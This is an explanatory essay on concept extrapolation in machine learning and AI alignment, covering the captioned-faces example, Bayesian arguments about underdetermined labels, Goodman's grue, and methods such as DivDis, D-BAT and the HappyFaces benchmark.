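# Whether choosing among concept extensions needs information beyond the training data

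## When features that always occurred together come apart

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned from examples to kinds of cases the examples did not include. When several features occurred together in every example, the examples fit more than one rule, and those rules give different answers for cases that have only some of those features. Researchers in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether a learner can find the right rule in its training data or needs additional information. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use "training data" to mean different things.

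### Smiling faces and the word "HAPPY"

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a post by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's start-up Aligned AI, gives a simple example. An image classifier is trained on photographs of faces with a word printed across them. Every smiling face is captioned "HAPPY" and labelled *happy*, and every non-smiling face is captioned "SAD" and labelled *sad*. The classifier then receives a smiling face captioned "SAD". The right answer is *happy* if its owners wanted a program that recognises emotions, but *sad* if they wanted one that reads text. Owners with either aim could have supplied exactly the same photographs and labels.

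| Expression | Caption | Label in the examples | Answer by the face | Answer by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | happy | happy | happy |
| Not smiling | SAD | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling | SAD | none | happy | sad |
| Not smiling | HAPPY | none | sad | happy |

A *concept* here is a way of sorting cases that people can teach by pointing at examples and then apply to new ones. A *candidate extension* is a function f that matches every labelled example (x, y) in the training set D, so that f(x) = y, and also gives answers on new kinds of inputs outside D. The face rule and the text rule are both candidate extensions, as are "happy only if the face smiles and the caption agrees" and "happy if either one does". The training labels fix the answer for two of the four combinations of face and caption. Each of the other two can be labelled either way, so these two features alone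 give 2 × 2 = 4 candidates.

The *intended extension* is the candidate that the labellers want, if they want a definite one. They need not have considered mismatched captions when labelling. Two features have *full correlation* when they agree on every training example, so that either one predicts every label. A *cross-type example* is an input on which such features disagree, such as the smiling face captioned "SAD".

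Full correlation is stricter than the strong correlations common in real datasets. A comment under the Aligned AI post compares the captioned faces with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which most but not all birds appear against the matching background. The labeled exceptions in Waterbirds are evidence against a rule that classifies by background, whereas the captioned faces include no exceptions to learn from.

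In an interview with Filan (2022), *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, either two zeros with the label "zero" or two ones with the label "one". It seems natural to say that these images have two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, and Armstrong called this a human judgment about which features matter. The upper left curve of a single zero would also distinguish the classes, as would hundreds of other fragments. Whether any of those fragments deserves attention depends on whether it ever appears without the rest.

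### Where the problem and its names come from

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that a machine with those values could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

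In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard's answer had treated telling two things apart and deciding whether a new thing belongs to a category as one ability. A superintelligence could obviously tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but it would still have to decide whether to classify the smiley as a smile. Yudkowsky gave a toy training set with three smiles as positive cases and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones, then a second set that added galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. A machine could count the molecular smileys as smiles or exclude them and, either way, agree with every label in the first set. He argued that the machine's choice depends on how it performs induction, while the correct choice depends on the preferences of the people who trained it. In the vocabulary above, the shape of a smile and its presence on a living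 person were fully correlated in training, and a molecular smiley is a cross-type example.

By then, Hibbard had amended his plan so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that a machine could mass-produce things resembling agreement just as it could mass-produce smiles.

The essay also retells a well-known story about a neural network that learned to separate cloudy days from sunny ones when the US Army wanted it to find camouflaged tanks. Yudkowsky could not trace the story and acknowledged that it may never have happened. Medical imaging provides a better documented case. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) recounts that many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. The classifier then does worse on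 patients who have not yet been treated, the group it was meant for.

Around 2020, Armstrong named the general phenomenon "model splintering", the breakdown of features or concepts when the world, or the model of it, changes. His essay on it opens *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts on the mathematics of changing world-models. In a later post, he and Gorman distinguished model splintering from three related terms. *Concept extrapolation* is the remedy, carrying a concept over from one world-model to another. *Value splintering* and *value extrapolation* are the corresponding terms when the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward function. A commenter asked how splintering differs from what machine-learning researchers already call underspecification, where many predictors do about equally well on the available data. For the captioned faces, the two terms describe nearly the same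 problem.

Splintering also happens beyond image captions. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of correlated features, using death as an example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and occurred together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that kept the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Armstrong told Filan that such cases lie on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, where the extension is trivial, to major changes in fundamental physics. He also said that some concepts have more successors than others. The old concept of energy has one clear successor in relativity, whereas "temperature" has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling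 of warmth.

### Three meanings of "training data"

In the narrow sense, training data means the *task labels*, the labelled examples given to teach the concept. Training data in this sense doesn't favour either the face rule or the text rule, because the two features are fully correlated and both rules reproduce every label. Any answer a classifier gives for the smiling face captioned "SAD" therefore depends partly on something other than these labels.

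A second sense adds *unlabelled data*, inputs without answers, often from the setting where people will use the concept. Suppose the classifier also receives unlabelled photographs in which all four combinations of face and caption occur. (The share of cross-type examples among them is the *mix rate*.) A learner can discover from these photographs that expressions and captions vary separately, so the face rule and the text rule are worth distinguishing. It still has no direct evidence about which rule its owners want. Lee and colleagues handle these two problems in separate stages. They first train several classifiers that all fit the labels but disagree on the unlabelled inputs, then pick one, and they point out that the second stage needs information the first did not use. Unlabelled data can therefore supply the candidates without determining which one to choose. It may still give hints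 about the concept's purpose. For example, if most of the photographs had no caption, a rule based on captions would be of little use.

*Pretraining data* is the large general body of text or images that a model learns from before it sees the task labels. It is training data in the broad sense, and including it could change whether choosing among concept extensions needs further information. A model pretrained on a great deal of writing about faces, moods and the purposes of image classifiers might predict that people who label photographs of faces as happy or sad are usually interested in the faces. If that prediction is right, the deciding information was in the training data, though not in the labels. But an owner who wants to classify emotions and an owner who wants to classify text can start from the same pretrained model, give it the same labelled photographs and use the same training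 procedure. Nothing then distinguishes the two cases, and a model that gives a single answer will be wrong for one of the owners.

### A prior, further data and further human input

Something has to break the tie, and the proposals fall under three headings that discussions of the subject often blur.

A *prior*, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour one candidate extension over another that fits the task labels equally well. It may come from the network's design, the training procedure or pretraining. Every learner that extends a concept has one, but the rule it favours may not be the one anyone wanted. Aligned AI suggests that an ordinary neural network might classify by the caption rather than the expression, since the printed word is more prominent. A pretraining corpus is part of the training data in the broad sense, but is a source of the prior if only the labels count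 as data. People who agree about everything a model does can therefore disagree about whether it went "beyond the training data".

I use *further data* to mean only additional observations, in which no one states what they want. The unlabelled photographs are one kind, and records of how the labels were produced would be another. It would help to learn, for example, that the people in the photographs had filled in a questionnaire about their mood, or that a program had produced the labels by reading the captions.

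*Further human input* is a statement of what someone wants, made after the original labelling or alongside it. A single label on a cross-type example is enough to decide between the face rule and the text rule. Aligned AI notes that this label is more useful than a correction to one image, because it bears on what the classifier is for. The owners could also write an instruction. Lee and colleagues propose showing a person a visualisation of the image regions that each classifier relies on, so that the person can pick the classifier that uses the right regions.

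It is easy to give a learner human input without noticing, while meaning only to give it a prior. In the comments on the Aligned AI post, a reader asked what would stop a contestant from cropping the photographs to train one classifier on the faces and another on the words. Cropping would give the learner a strong bias that came from a person. The reply was that this would be cheating, because the contestant would be using their own knowledge of what the features are. Another commenter said that in a commercial safety product he would want the engineers to use exactly that kind of knowledge.

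### The two positions

On one view, the training examples cannot settle the choice because every candidate extension reproduces their labels. A preference for one candidate has to come from a prior or from further human input, and a prior that no one has checked against the owners' wishes may favour the wrong one. Lee and colleagues hold a limited version of this view, writing that the labelled data alone give insufficient reason to prefer one near-perfect classifier over another. Yudkowsky goes much further. He thinks that no training data people could give an AI during its development would fully specify the boundary of a category like "good", because no one has yet thought of most of the borderline cases, and people would have to argue about them once someone did. Those who take this view tend to want systems that detect when features no longer occur together, work out the candidate extensions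 and ask people which one they intend.

On the other view, many rules fit the labels, but this matters little in practice because a capable learner favors some rules over others. One reason for this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that the structure of the world leads many different learners to the same summaries of it. Another is that models trained on human writing and photographs may pick up biases resembling human ones. In either case, a learner could usually recover the intended extension with little or no further help. Armstrong partly agrees, although his own work starts from the premise that training data is insufficient. When Filan raised the possibility of a preference that reverses once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, Armstrong said he would basically ignore such candidates unless something hinted at the reversal. He also told Filan that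 for an AI trained on videos of happy people, "make such videos" would fit the data best, but "make actual people happy" would be close behind and much easier to reach than a rule about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proven it.

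## The argument that the labels cannot decide

For the captioned faces, the argument that labels cannot settle how to extend a concept has four premises:

1. On every training photograph, the face rule and the caption rule give the same answer.
2. The labels are therefore equally likely whichever of the two rules the labellers intended.
3. Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their relative odds unchanged.
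4. Those odds came from something other than these labels.

So if a learner prefers one of the rules after seeing the labels, it preferred that rule before seeing them. Premise 1 is a fact about the training set, premise 3 is a theorem of probability, and premise 4 follows from the definition of a prior. Premise 2 depends on an assumption about how the labellers chose the photographs.

### Working out the odds

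Let H be a hypothesis about which rule the labellers intended, and D the labels they gave to a fixed set of photographs. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of H after a learner has seen D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior* probability of the hypothesis, P(D | H) is its *likelihood* (how probable the labels would be if it were true), and P(H | D) is its *posterior* probability. Dividing the equation for the face rule by the equation for the caption rule removes P(D):

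P(face | D) / P(caption | D) = [P(D | face) / P(D | caption)] × [P(face) / P(caption)]

Suppose labellers write the wrong label 5% of the time, independently for each photograph. Each label then multiplies a rule's likelihood by 0.95 if it matches the rule and by 0.05 if it conflicts. Under full correlation, each label matches both rules or conflicts with both, so the two likelihoods are equal. Labelling mistakes don't help distinguish the rules, because a smiling face captioned "HAPPY" but labelled *sad* counts equally against both.

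Suppose a learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the caption, perhaps because print is easier to pick out than an expression. It then sees 1,000 labels that all agree with both rules. The probability of getting those labels is the same under either rule, 0.95 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 in 10²³. So the odds stay at 4 to 1, and another million labels of the same kind would not change them.

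A single cross-type label has far more effect. If a labeller marks a smiling face captioned "SAD" as *happy*, that label has probability 0.95 under the face rule and 0.05 under the caption rule, a ratio of 19.

| Evidence so far | Factor in favour of the face | Odds, face to caption | Probability of the face rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1,000 agreeing labels | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
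| One cross-type label, *happy* | 19 | 19 to 4 | about 83% |
| A second, independent one | 19 | 361 to 4 | about 99% |

These figures depend on the error rate and on the labels being independent. At a 20% error rate, the factor falls from 19 to 4, and the first cross-type label only brings the odds to even. Two labels from a person who misread the instructions are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. A few independent labels can outweigh even a strong prior. Starting from odds of a million to one in favour of the caption, five independent cross-type labels at the 5% error rate would make the face rule more likely.

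If a learner gives the intended extension a prior of zero, no number of labels can raise it. In practice, this happens when the learner never considers that extension. In his AXRP interview with Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that getting the right extension among the candidates was one of the bigger challenges, and that doing so would solve most of the problem.

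The 1,000 agreeing labels do eliminate other rules. Suppose the learner initially gave the caption rule a probability of 40%, the face rule 10%, and the remaining 50% to rules about hair colour, lighting and so on that the labels contradict. Afterwards the caption rule has 80% and the face rule 20%. The caption rule gained 40 percentage points and the face rule 10, but both doubled, and all of the increase came from eliminating the rules about hair, lighting and so on. Someone who saw only the learner's confidence in the caption rule rise to 80% might mistakenly think that the labels had favoured captions over expressions.

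Premise 2 is about the labels *given* the photographs, but the choice of photographs can also carry information. Someone who wanted a program to tell two printed words apart would have little reason to collect a thousand portraits. If people who want to recognise emotions are ten times as likely to assemble such a collection as people who want to read text, the choice of photographs alone changes the odds from 4 to 1 for the caption to 10 to 4 for the face, a probability of about 71%. This leaves a gap in any claim that the whole *dataset* cannot settle the choice. However, a learner can use this information only if it knows something about why people build image classifiers, and a network that has seen only captioned faces does not.

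### Why more of the same data does not help

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assigning probabilities to what the labellers meant. They start from a distribution p(x, y) that generates inputs with their labels, and a set ℱ of functions that a learner could end up with. The *risk* L_p(f) of a function is its average loss on examples from that distribution. For any ε ≥ 0, the *ε-optimal set* is

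ℱ^ε = { f ∈ ℱ | L_p(f) ≤ ε }

If the loss counts mistakes, setting ε to 0.01 admits every function that is wrong on at most 1% of examples. The definition covers the whole distribution, not just the examples drawn from it, so every function in the set also does well on new examples from the same source. Engineers normally check a classifier on labelled examples held back from training. When ε is small, this check cannot separate the functions in the set, because they give nearly identical predictions on such examples. The face rule and the caption rule would both get perfect scores, however many captioned faces of the original two kinds the engineers had held back.

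Suppose the correlation were strong but not full, with mismatched captions on 1% of the photographs, and the labellers went by the face without making mistakes. The caption rule would then have a risk of 0.01, so enough data could expose it. It would belong to the set for ε = 0.01 but not for ε = 0.005. With full correlation its risk is exactly zero, so even the set for ε = 0 includes it, as Lee and colleagues point out.

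A few cross-type examples in the training set would therefore make premise 1 false, and the rest of the argument would no longer apply. If 10 of the 1,000 photographs had mismatched captions, for example, nine of those labels might follow the face and one the caption. At the 5% error rate, each label favours the reading it follows by a factor of 19, so the ten labels together would favour the face by a factor of 19⁸, or about 17 billion, and the prior odds of 4 to 1 would hardly matter.

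Those sums describe an ideal reasoner, but Lee and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained real networks. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that one class always contained a zero and a car and the other a one and a truck. They wanted the networks to classify by vehicle. Trained on these images, networks using three existing methods scored no better than 50% on test images in which digits and vehicles varied independently. A classifier that used only the digits would score 50%, because the digit and vehicle match the same class in half of those images. As the researchers added more of the missing combinations to the labelled data, the task became more like ordinary learning, and the existing methods caught up with the researchers' own method, which used unlabelled images as well as labelled ones.

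Lee and colleagues conclude that a learner's beliefs should cover the ε-optimal set as fully as possible, giving some weight to many different functions. They cite the maximum entropy principle, the advice to spread belief over all the possibilities that fit what one knows. But a learner can spread belief over a set in many ways, and the choice can determine what it predicts.

### Goodman's "grue" and the charge of proving too much

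If the four premises are sound, they seem to apply to everything anyone has learned from examples. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard illustration. An object is *grue* if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If green is the right property to project, emeralds first examined after t will be green, but if grue is, they will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which one can extend from observed cases to new ones, from non-projectible ones.

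The face rule also has a grue-like rival. The rule "go by the face until the end of next year, and by the caption after that" fits all the labels in the table above, including the two cross-type ones. If full correlation means that the labels can't determine which rule is right, they can't determine it here either, although nobody would hesitate over which rule to use. This looks like a reason to reject the argument.

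The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts the result instead. In *No Model, No Inference*, he shows that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that the emeralds examined so far are green. Each therefore has a likelihood of 1, so any difference in their posterior probabilities must come from their priors. Sober doesn't think people can justify a prior just by reporting how plausible something feels. He suggests that people expect emeralds to stay green because they hold theories about the world, for example that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour. These theories already include assumptions about the future. He argues that past observations alone cannot show even what will *probably* happen next.

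Sober also separates confirming a generalisation from confirming a prediction, a distinction that matters when someone judges a classifier by its track record. If an urn is filled with 1,000 balls from a source that is half red and half green, drawing 250 without replacement and finding them all green raises the probability that the whole urn is green. It doesn't raise the probability that the next ball is green, because each ball's colour was an independent matter of chance. (Sober puts each ball back, which weakens his example, since the next draw might be a green ball that has already come up.) Similarly, a thousand correct answers raise the probability that a classifier always does what its owner wants, since they remove a thousand chances for it to fail, but they may provide no evidence about how it will handle the first photograph with a mismatched caption.

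Treating all the possibilities alike, without favouring any, can mean at least three things. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, works through the case of two emeralds, each either green (G) or blue (B), which gives four possible sequences (GG, GB, BG and BB). One can assign equal probability to the four sequences, to the possible numbers of green emeralds (none, one or two), or to the possible numbers of grue emeralds, where an emerald is grue if it is green and comes first or blue and comes second.

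| What gets equal probability | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The learner in the first row never learns anything. After 99 green emeralds, it still gives the hundredth an even chance of being green. Neth credits the logician George Boole with noticing this problem first, in 1854, and traces the No Free Lunch theorem in machine learning to the same idea. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms are equally accurate on average if every possibility is equally probable beforehand. In the second row, a green emerald makes another green one more likely, as most people would expect, while in the third it makes another green one less likely. All three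 learners began with even odds on the colour of the first emerald, and each could be called impartial on that basis.

The first row has a counterpart among the captioned faces. A learner that gives each of the four candidate rules a probability of 1/4 gives a smiling face captioned "SAD" a probability of 1/2 of being *happy*. If it then learns for certain that the answer is *happy*, only the face rule and the rule "happy if either the face or the caption says so" remain. These disagree about an unsmiling face captioned "HAPPY", so the learner gives that photograph a probability of 1/2 too. The advice to spread belief over the ε-optimal set would therefore prevent any learning about new kinds of cases if the prior were uniform over every function. Lee and colleagues avoid this because they train only a few classifiers, which leaves out nearly all of the set.

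"Grue" has a date built into its definition, but so would "green" for people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed first, green if observed later). They would define "green" as grue if observed first and bleen if observed later, and would consider it the artificial word. Neth considers *exchangeability* as a more principled reason to exclude grue-based priors. It means giving the same probability to any two sequences that contain the same number of green emeralds in a different order. With three emeralds, this rules out the grue-based prior, which gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12. But one could equally well demand exchangeability for grue and bleen, which would rule out the ordinary prior.

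Neth does give a reason to prefer the ordinary version that is independent of vocabulary. If someone samples emeralds at random, and the emeralds' colours are independent of when people look at them, the order of the observations should not matter. This is an assumption about how the observer obtained the emeralds, much like Sober's assumption about their structure. A drawback of exchangeability is that a learner with an exchangeable prior will never expect an alternating pattern to continue, as most people would after a long run of green, blue, green, blue. Neth leaves open which prior to choose.

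The grue problem shows that the four premises hold for all learning from examples, so it doesn't refute them. It does make their conclusion less alarming, because people learn colours, animals and words well even though the same argument applies to each.

### A preference that reverses with the blockchain

Filan raised a version of the problem about goals. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. If someone has always wanted a high bank balance, everything they have done so far is equally consistent with continuing to want one and with wanting a low balance once the blockchain passes a length it has not yet reached. Filan asked whether this was an impossibility result, since a new feature of the world might be irrelevant, like one more block, or extremely important, like something that switched off everyone's consciousness.

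Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly and that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing. He first suggested acting cautiously across many extensions at once by looking for outcomes that do fairly well on all of them. Filan replied that this fails for a preference and its exact reverse, because they have nothing in common to aim for. Armstrong called this approach a placeholder and granted that it doesn't really work for directly opposed values.

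Armstrong then suggested that odd extensions would tend to cancel out. For every candidate on which a person starts to want the opposite, he argued, there is another on which they want the same thing twice as much, and there is no particular reason to prefer either. Filan pointed out that averaging a value with its reverse gives zero, so cancellation might leave a person who cares about nothing. Armstrong answered that the reversal and the doubling should cancel each other and leave the original preference unchanged. But with equal weights, a reversal (−1) and a doubling (+2) average to +0.5, which keeps the direction of the preference but halves its strength. Even this result depends on the choice of equal weights, which is a prior. Filan made much the same objection when he asked how the cancellation would get into the system without someone simply declaring the two candidates equally valid.

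Armstrong said that the difficulty seemed exactly analogous to the problem of induction, and Filan observed that for induction one can have a prior. Armstrong suggested basing a prior partly on complexity, which counts against a rule with an arbitrary switch in it, though he didn't want to rely on it too much. He thought a better source was the rest of human values, none of which turn into their opposites for no reason. He would also use *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about what their preferences should be like. Most people would say no if asked whether they would like to start valuing the opposite of what they value now when the blockchain gets longer. He added that deriving values from observed behaviour requires assumptions connecting the two.

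I think this is a good answer to the blockchain problem, but it works by supplying what is missing under the four premises. Records of other human values, people's statements about their own preferences and a penalty for complexity are all separate from the examples that taught the preference. The answer is also much stronger for blockchains than for captions. Nobody wants their preferences to depend on the length of the blockchain, so almost any evidence about people counts against that candidate. But many people want programs that read text, so general knowledge of human values doesn't show which of the two programs a particular owner had in mind.

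Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, encountered another form of the argument in an online discussion about whether a system could safely extend human concepts beyond the cases people can check. A commenter proposed imagining two situations with the same labelled examples and background information but different right answers to some new question. No learner can be right in both, so one that must never wrongly say yes has to answer no. Flint objected that the same reasoning would rule out statistical learning. A person who supplies labelled pictures of cats and dogs might always have been asking about something else, he wrote, "but in practice it's not like that". He added that people learn one another's concepts from very small sets of examples and can often see that someone else has understood.

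The commenter's reasoning is correct about guarantees, which were the subject of the discussion. Ordinary statistical learning aims only for a low error rate on further examples from the same source, and both the face rule and the caption rule achieve that. Ensuring even this requires some restriction on the candidates, as the No Free Lunch theorem shows. Flint's "in practice" is a claim about how often the second situation occurs. It is rare enough to ignore for cats and dogs, but both situations are realistic for captioned faces.

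### The strict conclusion and the practical one

"The training data cannot decide" can mean two things. The strict claim is that no set of labels extends a concept to new kinds of cases without a prior. This follows from the four premises, and it holds for emeralds and for every image classifier, whether or not the classifier works well. It does not establish how often learners go wrong. A learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the face rule also keeps those odds after 1,000 labels that fit both rules, and it will handle mismatched captions as most people would wish.

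The strict conclusion is compatible with proofs that an extension is *identifiable*, meaning that the stated data and assumptions together determine it uniquely. Theorists sometimes prove this. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) studies models in which attributes act on hidden concepts, which in turn generate the data. If two such models agree on the features for every observed attribute, then under the paper's conditions they also agree on the features for an unobserved attribute exactly when certain algebraic identities still hold for it. Any guarantee about the unobserved attribute therefore includes an assumption that covers more than the observed ones. This assumption plays the same role as shared structure in Sober's emerald example.

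The practical conclusion is that the priors of the learners people can build favour an unintended extension often enough, or in important enough cases, that people must add something. This is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the strict conclusion. It might be true for small networks trained from scratch but false for large pretrained models, or true for human values but false for cats and dogs. The 50% scores in the digit-and-vehicle experiment are evidence for it, but only for that task and those training methods.

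Opponents dispute only the practical conclusion. Flint's reply about cats and dogs appeals to what happens in practice, and Armstrong's reply to Filan mostly proposes sources for a suitable prior. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a comparable argument about the goals of AI systems. Natural selection could not give humans a direct motive to pursue genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. But AI systems will plausibly have concepts like helpfulness and honesty early in their training, and the essay argues that this makes such concepts more likely to structure their goals. It grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. In the terms used here, the essay claims that the prior leans towards the intended extension, which is compatible with all four premises.

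When both sides keep to these claims, they disagree about the size and direction of the prior odds. Tests on cross-type examples would help by showing how learners respond and how often their answers match what people wanted. More labels of the original kind can't settle the disagreement, and neither can a higher score on held-back examples.

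## How unlabelled data and a few human answers can decide

A learner can choose between the face rule and the caption rule using one label on a photograph of a smiling face captioned "SAD". This works only if the learner already has both rules among its candidates and someone picks out that photograph to label. Finding candidate rules is therefore a separate task from choosing among them, and unlabelled data helps mainly with finding them.

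### Finding out which features come apart

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong used his images of two matching digits to explain what unlabelled data contributes. A learner could sort these images by any of hundreds of strokes and curves. If it then sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the useful features are the top digit and the bottom digit. If it instead sees images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features become useful.

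Unlabelled images can greatly reduce the number of extensions to choose among. Suppose an image has n two-valued features, all fully correlated in the labelled images. The features can combine in 2ⁿ ways, but the labels cover only two of them. A rule could classify each of the other 2ⁿ − 2 combinations either way, so there are 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 2) candidate extensions. Two features give four candidates, as with the captioned faces, and ten features give 2¹⁰²², or about 4 × 10³⁰⁷. But if only whole digits vary in the unlabelled images, just two new combinations occur there, so there are only four ways to classify them, however many strokes a rule could have used.

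Lee and colleagues make the same move formally. Given a set 𝒟 of unlabelled inputs, they group together functions in the ε-optimal set that give the same answers throughout 𝒟:

f ~ g if f(x) = g(x) for every x in 𝒟

The learner then only has to compare groups of rules. A rule that uses the upper left curve of the top digit is in the same group as one that uses the whole top digit, because they agree on every image in 𝒟. They may still disagree on later images, such as one with a smudged digit, and the learner would need new data to detect this.

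None of this shows which digit the labels are about, since owners with either aim could have collected the same images.

### Training heads to disagree

Ordinary training produces one classifier, so researchers need a way to get several out of the same labels. The method that Lee and colleagues published in 2022, DivDis (short for "Diversify and Disambiguate"), uses one network with several *heads*, output layers that share the network's internal processing but give separate answers. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

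1. A *cross-entropy* loss penalises each head for wrong or hesitant answers on the labelled images, so every head learns to fit the labels.
2. A *mutual information* loss penalises a pair of heads if one head's answers on the unlabelled images help predict the other's.
3. An optional loss keeps each head's overall proportion of answers on the unlabelled images close to a proportion the engineers choose, such as the one in the labelled data. Without it, a head could answer *happy* to every unlabelled photograph.

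If ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ are the answers of heads i and j, the mutual information loss is

L_MI = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the actual joint distribution of the heads' answers with the one they would have if the heads were independent. It is zero when the heads are independent.

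If all four combinations of face and caption are equally common in the unlabelled photographs, a face head and a caption head agree on half of them. Neither answer helps predict the other, so their mutual information is 0. Two caption heads always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for yes-or-no answers. A caption head and its exact opposite always disagree, but their mutual information is also 1 bit because each answer determines the other. Lee and colleagues penalise dependence rather than simply rewarding disagreement because a head and its opposite rely on the same feature.

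The losses also favour some candidate rules over others. The rules "happy only if the face and the caption both say so" and "happy if either does" have a mutual information of about 0.12 bits on these photographs. The first labels a quarter of the photographs *happy* and the second labels three quarters, which the third loss penalises if the engineers set the proportion at half. DivDis therefore favours the rules that use only the face or only the caption over the two that combine them. That preference is a prior that comes from the design of the losses.

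To choose a head, DivDis scores every unlabelled image x by the total difference between the heads' answers, the sum of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs. A person labels the m images with the highest scores, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. With a face head and a caption head, a smiling face captioned "SAD" scores close to the maximum and one captioned "HAPPY" close to zero. People can instead label a random selection of images before training has finished, but they will then label some images that all the heads answer alike, which doesn't help choose a head.

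### What DivDis achieved in 2022

Lee and colleagues made a fully correlated version of Waterbirds by removing the labelled images in which the background didn't match the bird. The unlabelled images still included such mismatches. The researchers then measured *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
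|---|---|
| One network, trained in the ordinary way | 7.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble (two networks trained separately) | 34.8% |
| The same ensemble, with DivDis's method of choosing | 36.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Adding DivDis's choosing step to the ordinary ensemble made almost no difference. Labels on cross-type images can help select a bird classifier only if training has produced one, and two networks trained separately tend to learn similar rules.

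Once the heads had diverged, choosing one took few labels. On fully correlated data, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that each had 128. One of these methods added the new examples to the training set, and the other retrained only a network's last layer on them. In the digit-and-vehicle experiment, one well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head, as were 32 labels on randomly chosen images. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on that task, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

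The gains were smaller on other tasks. On the chest X-rays of patients who had no chest drain, DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a patient with the disease above one without it. Another test used images made of four smaller pictures, any one of which could predict the label. DivDis with four heads found a classifier for the handwritten digits that was 99.4% accurate. Its best classifier for the hardest of the four pictures reached only 53.4%, barely above guessing, so a user who wanted that feature would have had no good head to choose. A network trained directly on that picture could reach 68.7%.

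### How much of the unlabelled data must be cross-type

Aligned AI turned the captioned faces into a benchmark called HappyFaces. Contestants get labelled photographs in which the face and caption always match, plus a set of unlabelled photographs, and must produce a face classifier and a caption classifier. The score is the average accuracy of the two, so submitting the caption classifier twice would earn 75% (100% on captions and 50% on faces). An algorithm must score above 75% to show that it has separated the features.

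The benchmark varies the mix rate, the share of unlabelled photographs that are cross-type. It gives more credit for succeeding at low rates, because a system that needs thousands of cross-type photographs to detect a problem would detect it late.

DivDis works less well at low mix rates because its loss rewards independence between heads. If 10% of the photographs are cross-type and everything else is balanced, a perfect face head and a perfect caption head agree 90% of the time and have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. Two heads that disagreed on half of the photographs could have a lower loss, even though at least one of them would be wrong about many ordinary photographs.

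Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, with a different built-in assumption. It trains one network in the usual way, then trains another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the original network on the unlabelled images. For each of these images the loss is

−log[ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the original network gives to answer 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks give different answers. The reasoning is that no one knows the right answers on the new images, so it makes sense to look for the rule that fits the labels and differs most from the one already learned. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some function does well both on the training data and in the new setting. The loss reaches its minimum when the networks disagree on every unlabelled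 image, which is only correct if the mix rate is 100%.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much these assumptions matter. They again paired digits with vehicles and varied only the mix rate of the unlabelled images. D-BAT did best at 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from those values. Neither training more heads nor changing the weight on disagreement made up for the loss.

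### Disagreeing only on some examples

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues try to remove this sensitivity. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), encourages heads to disagree only on the examples where they already disagree most.

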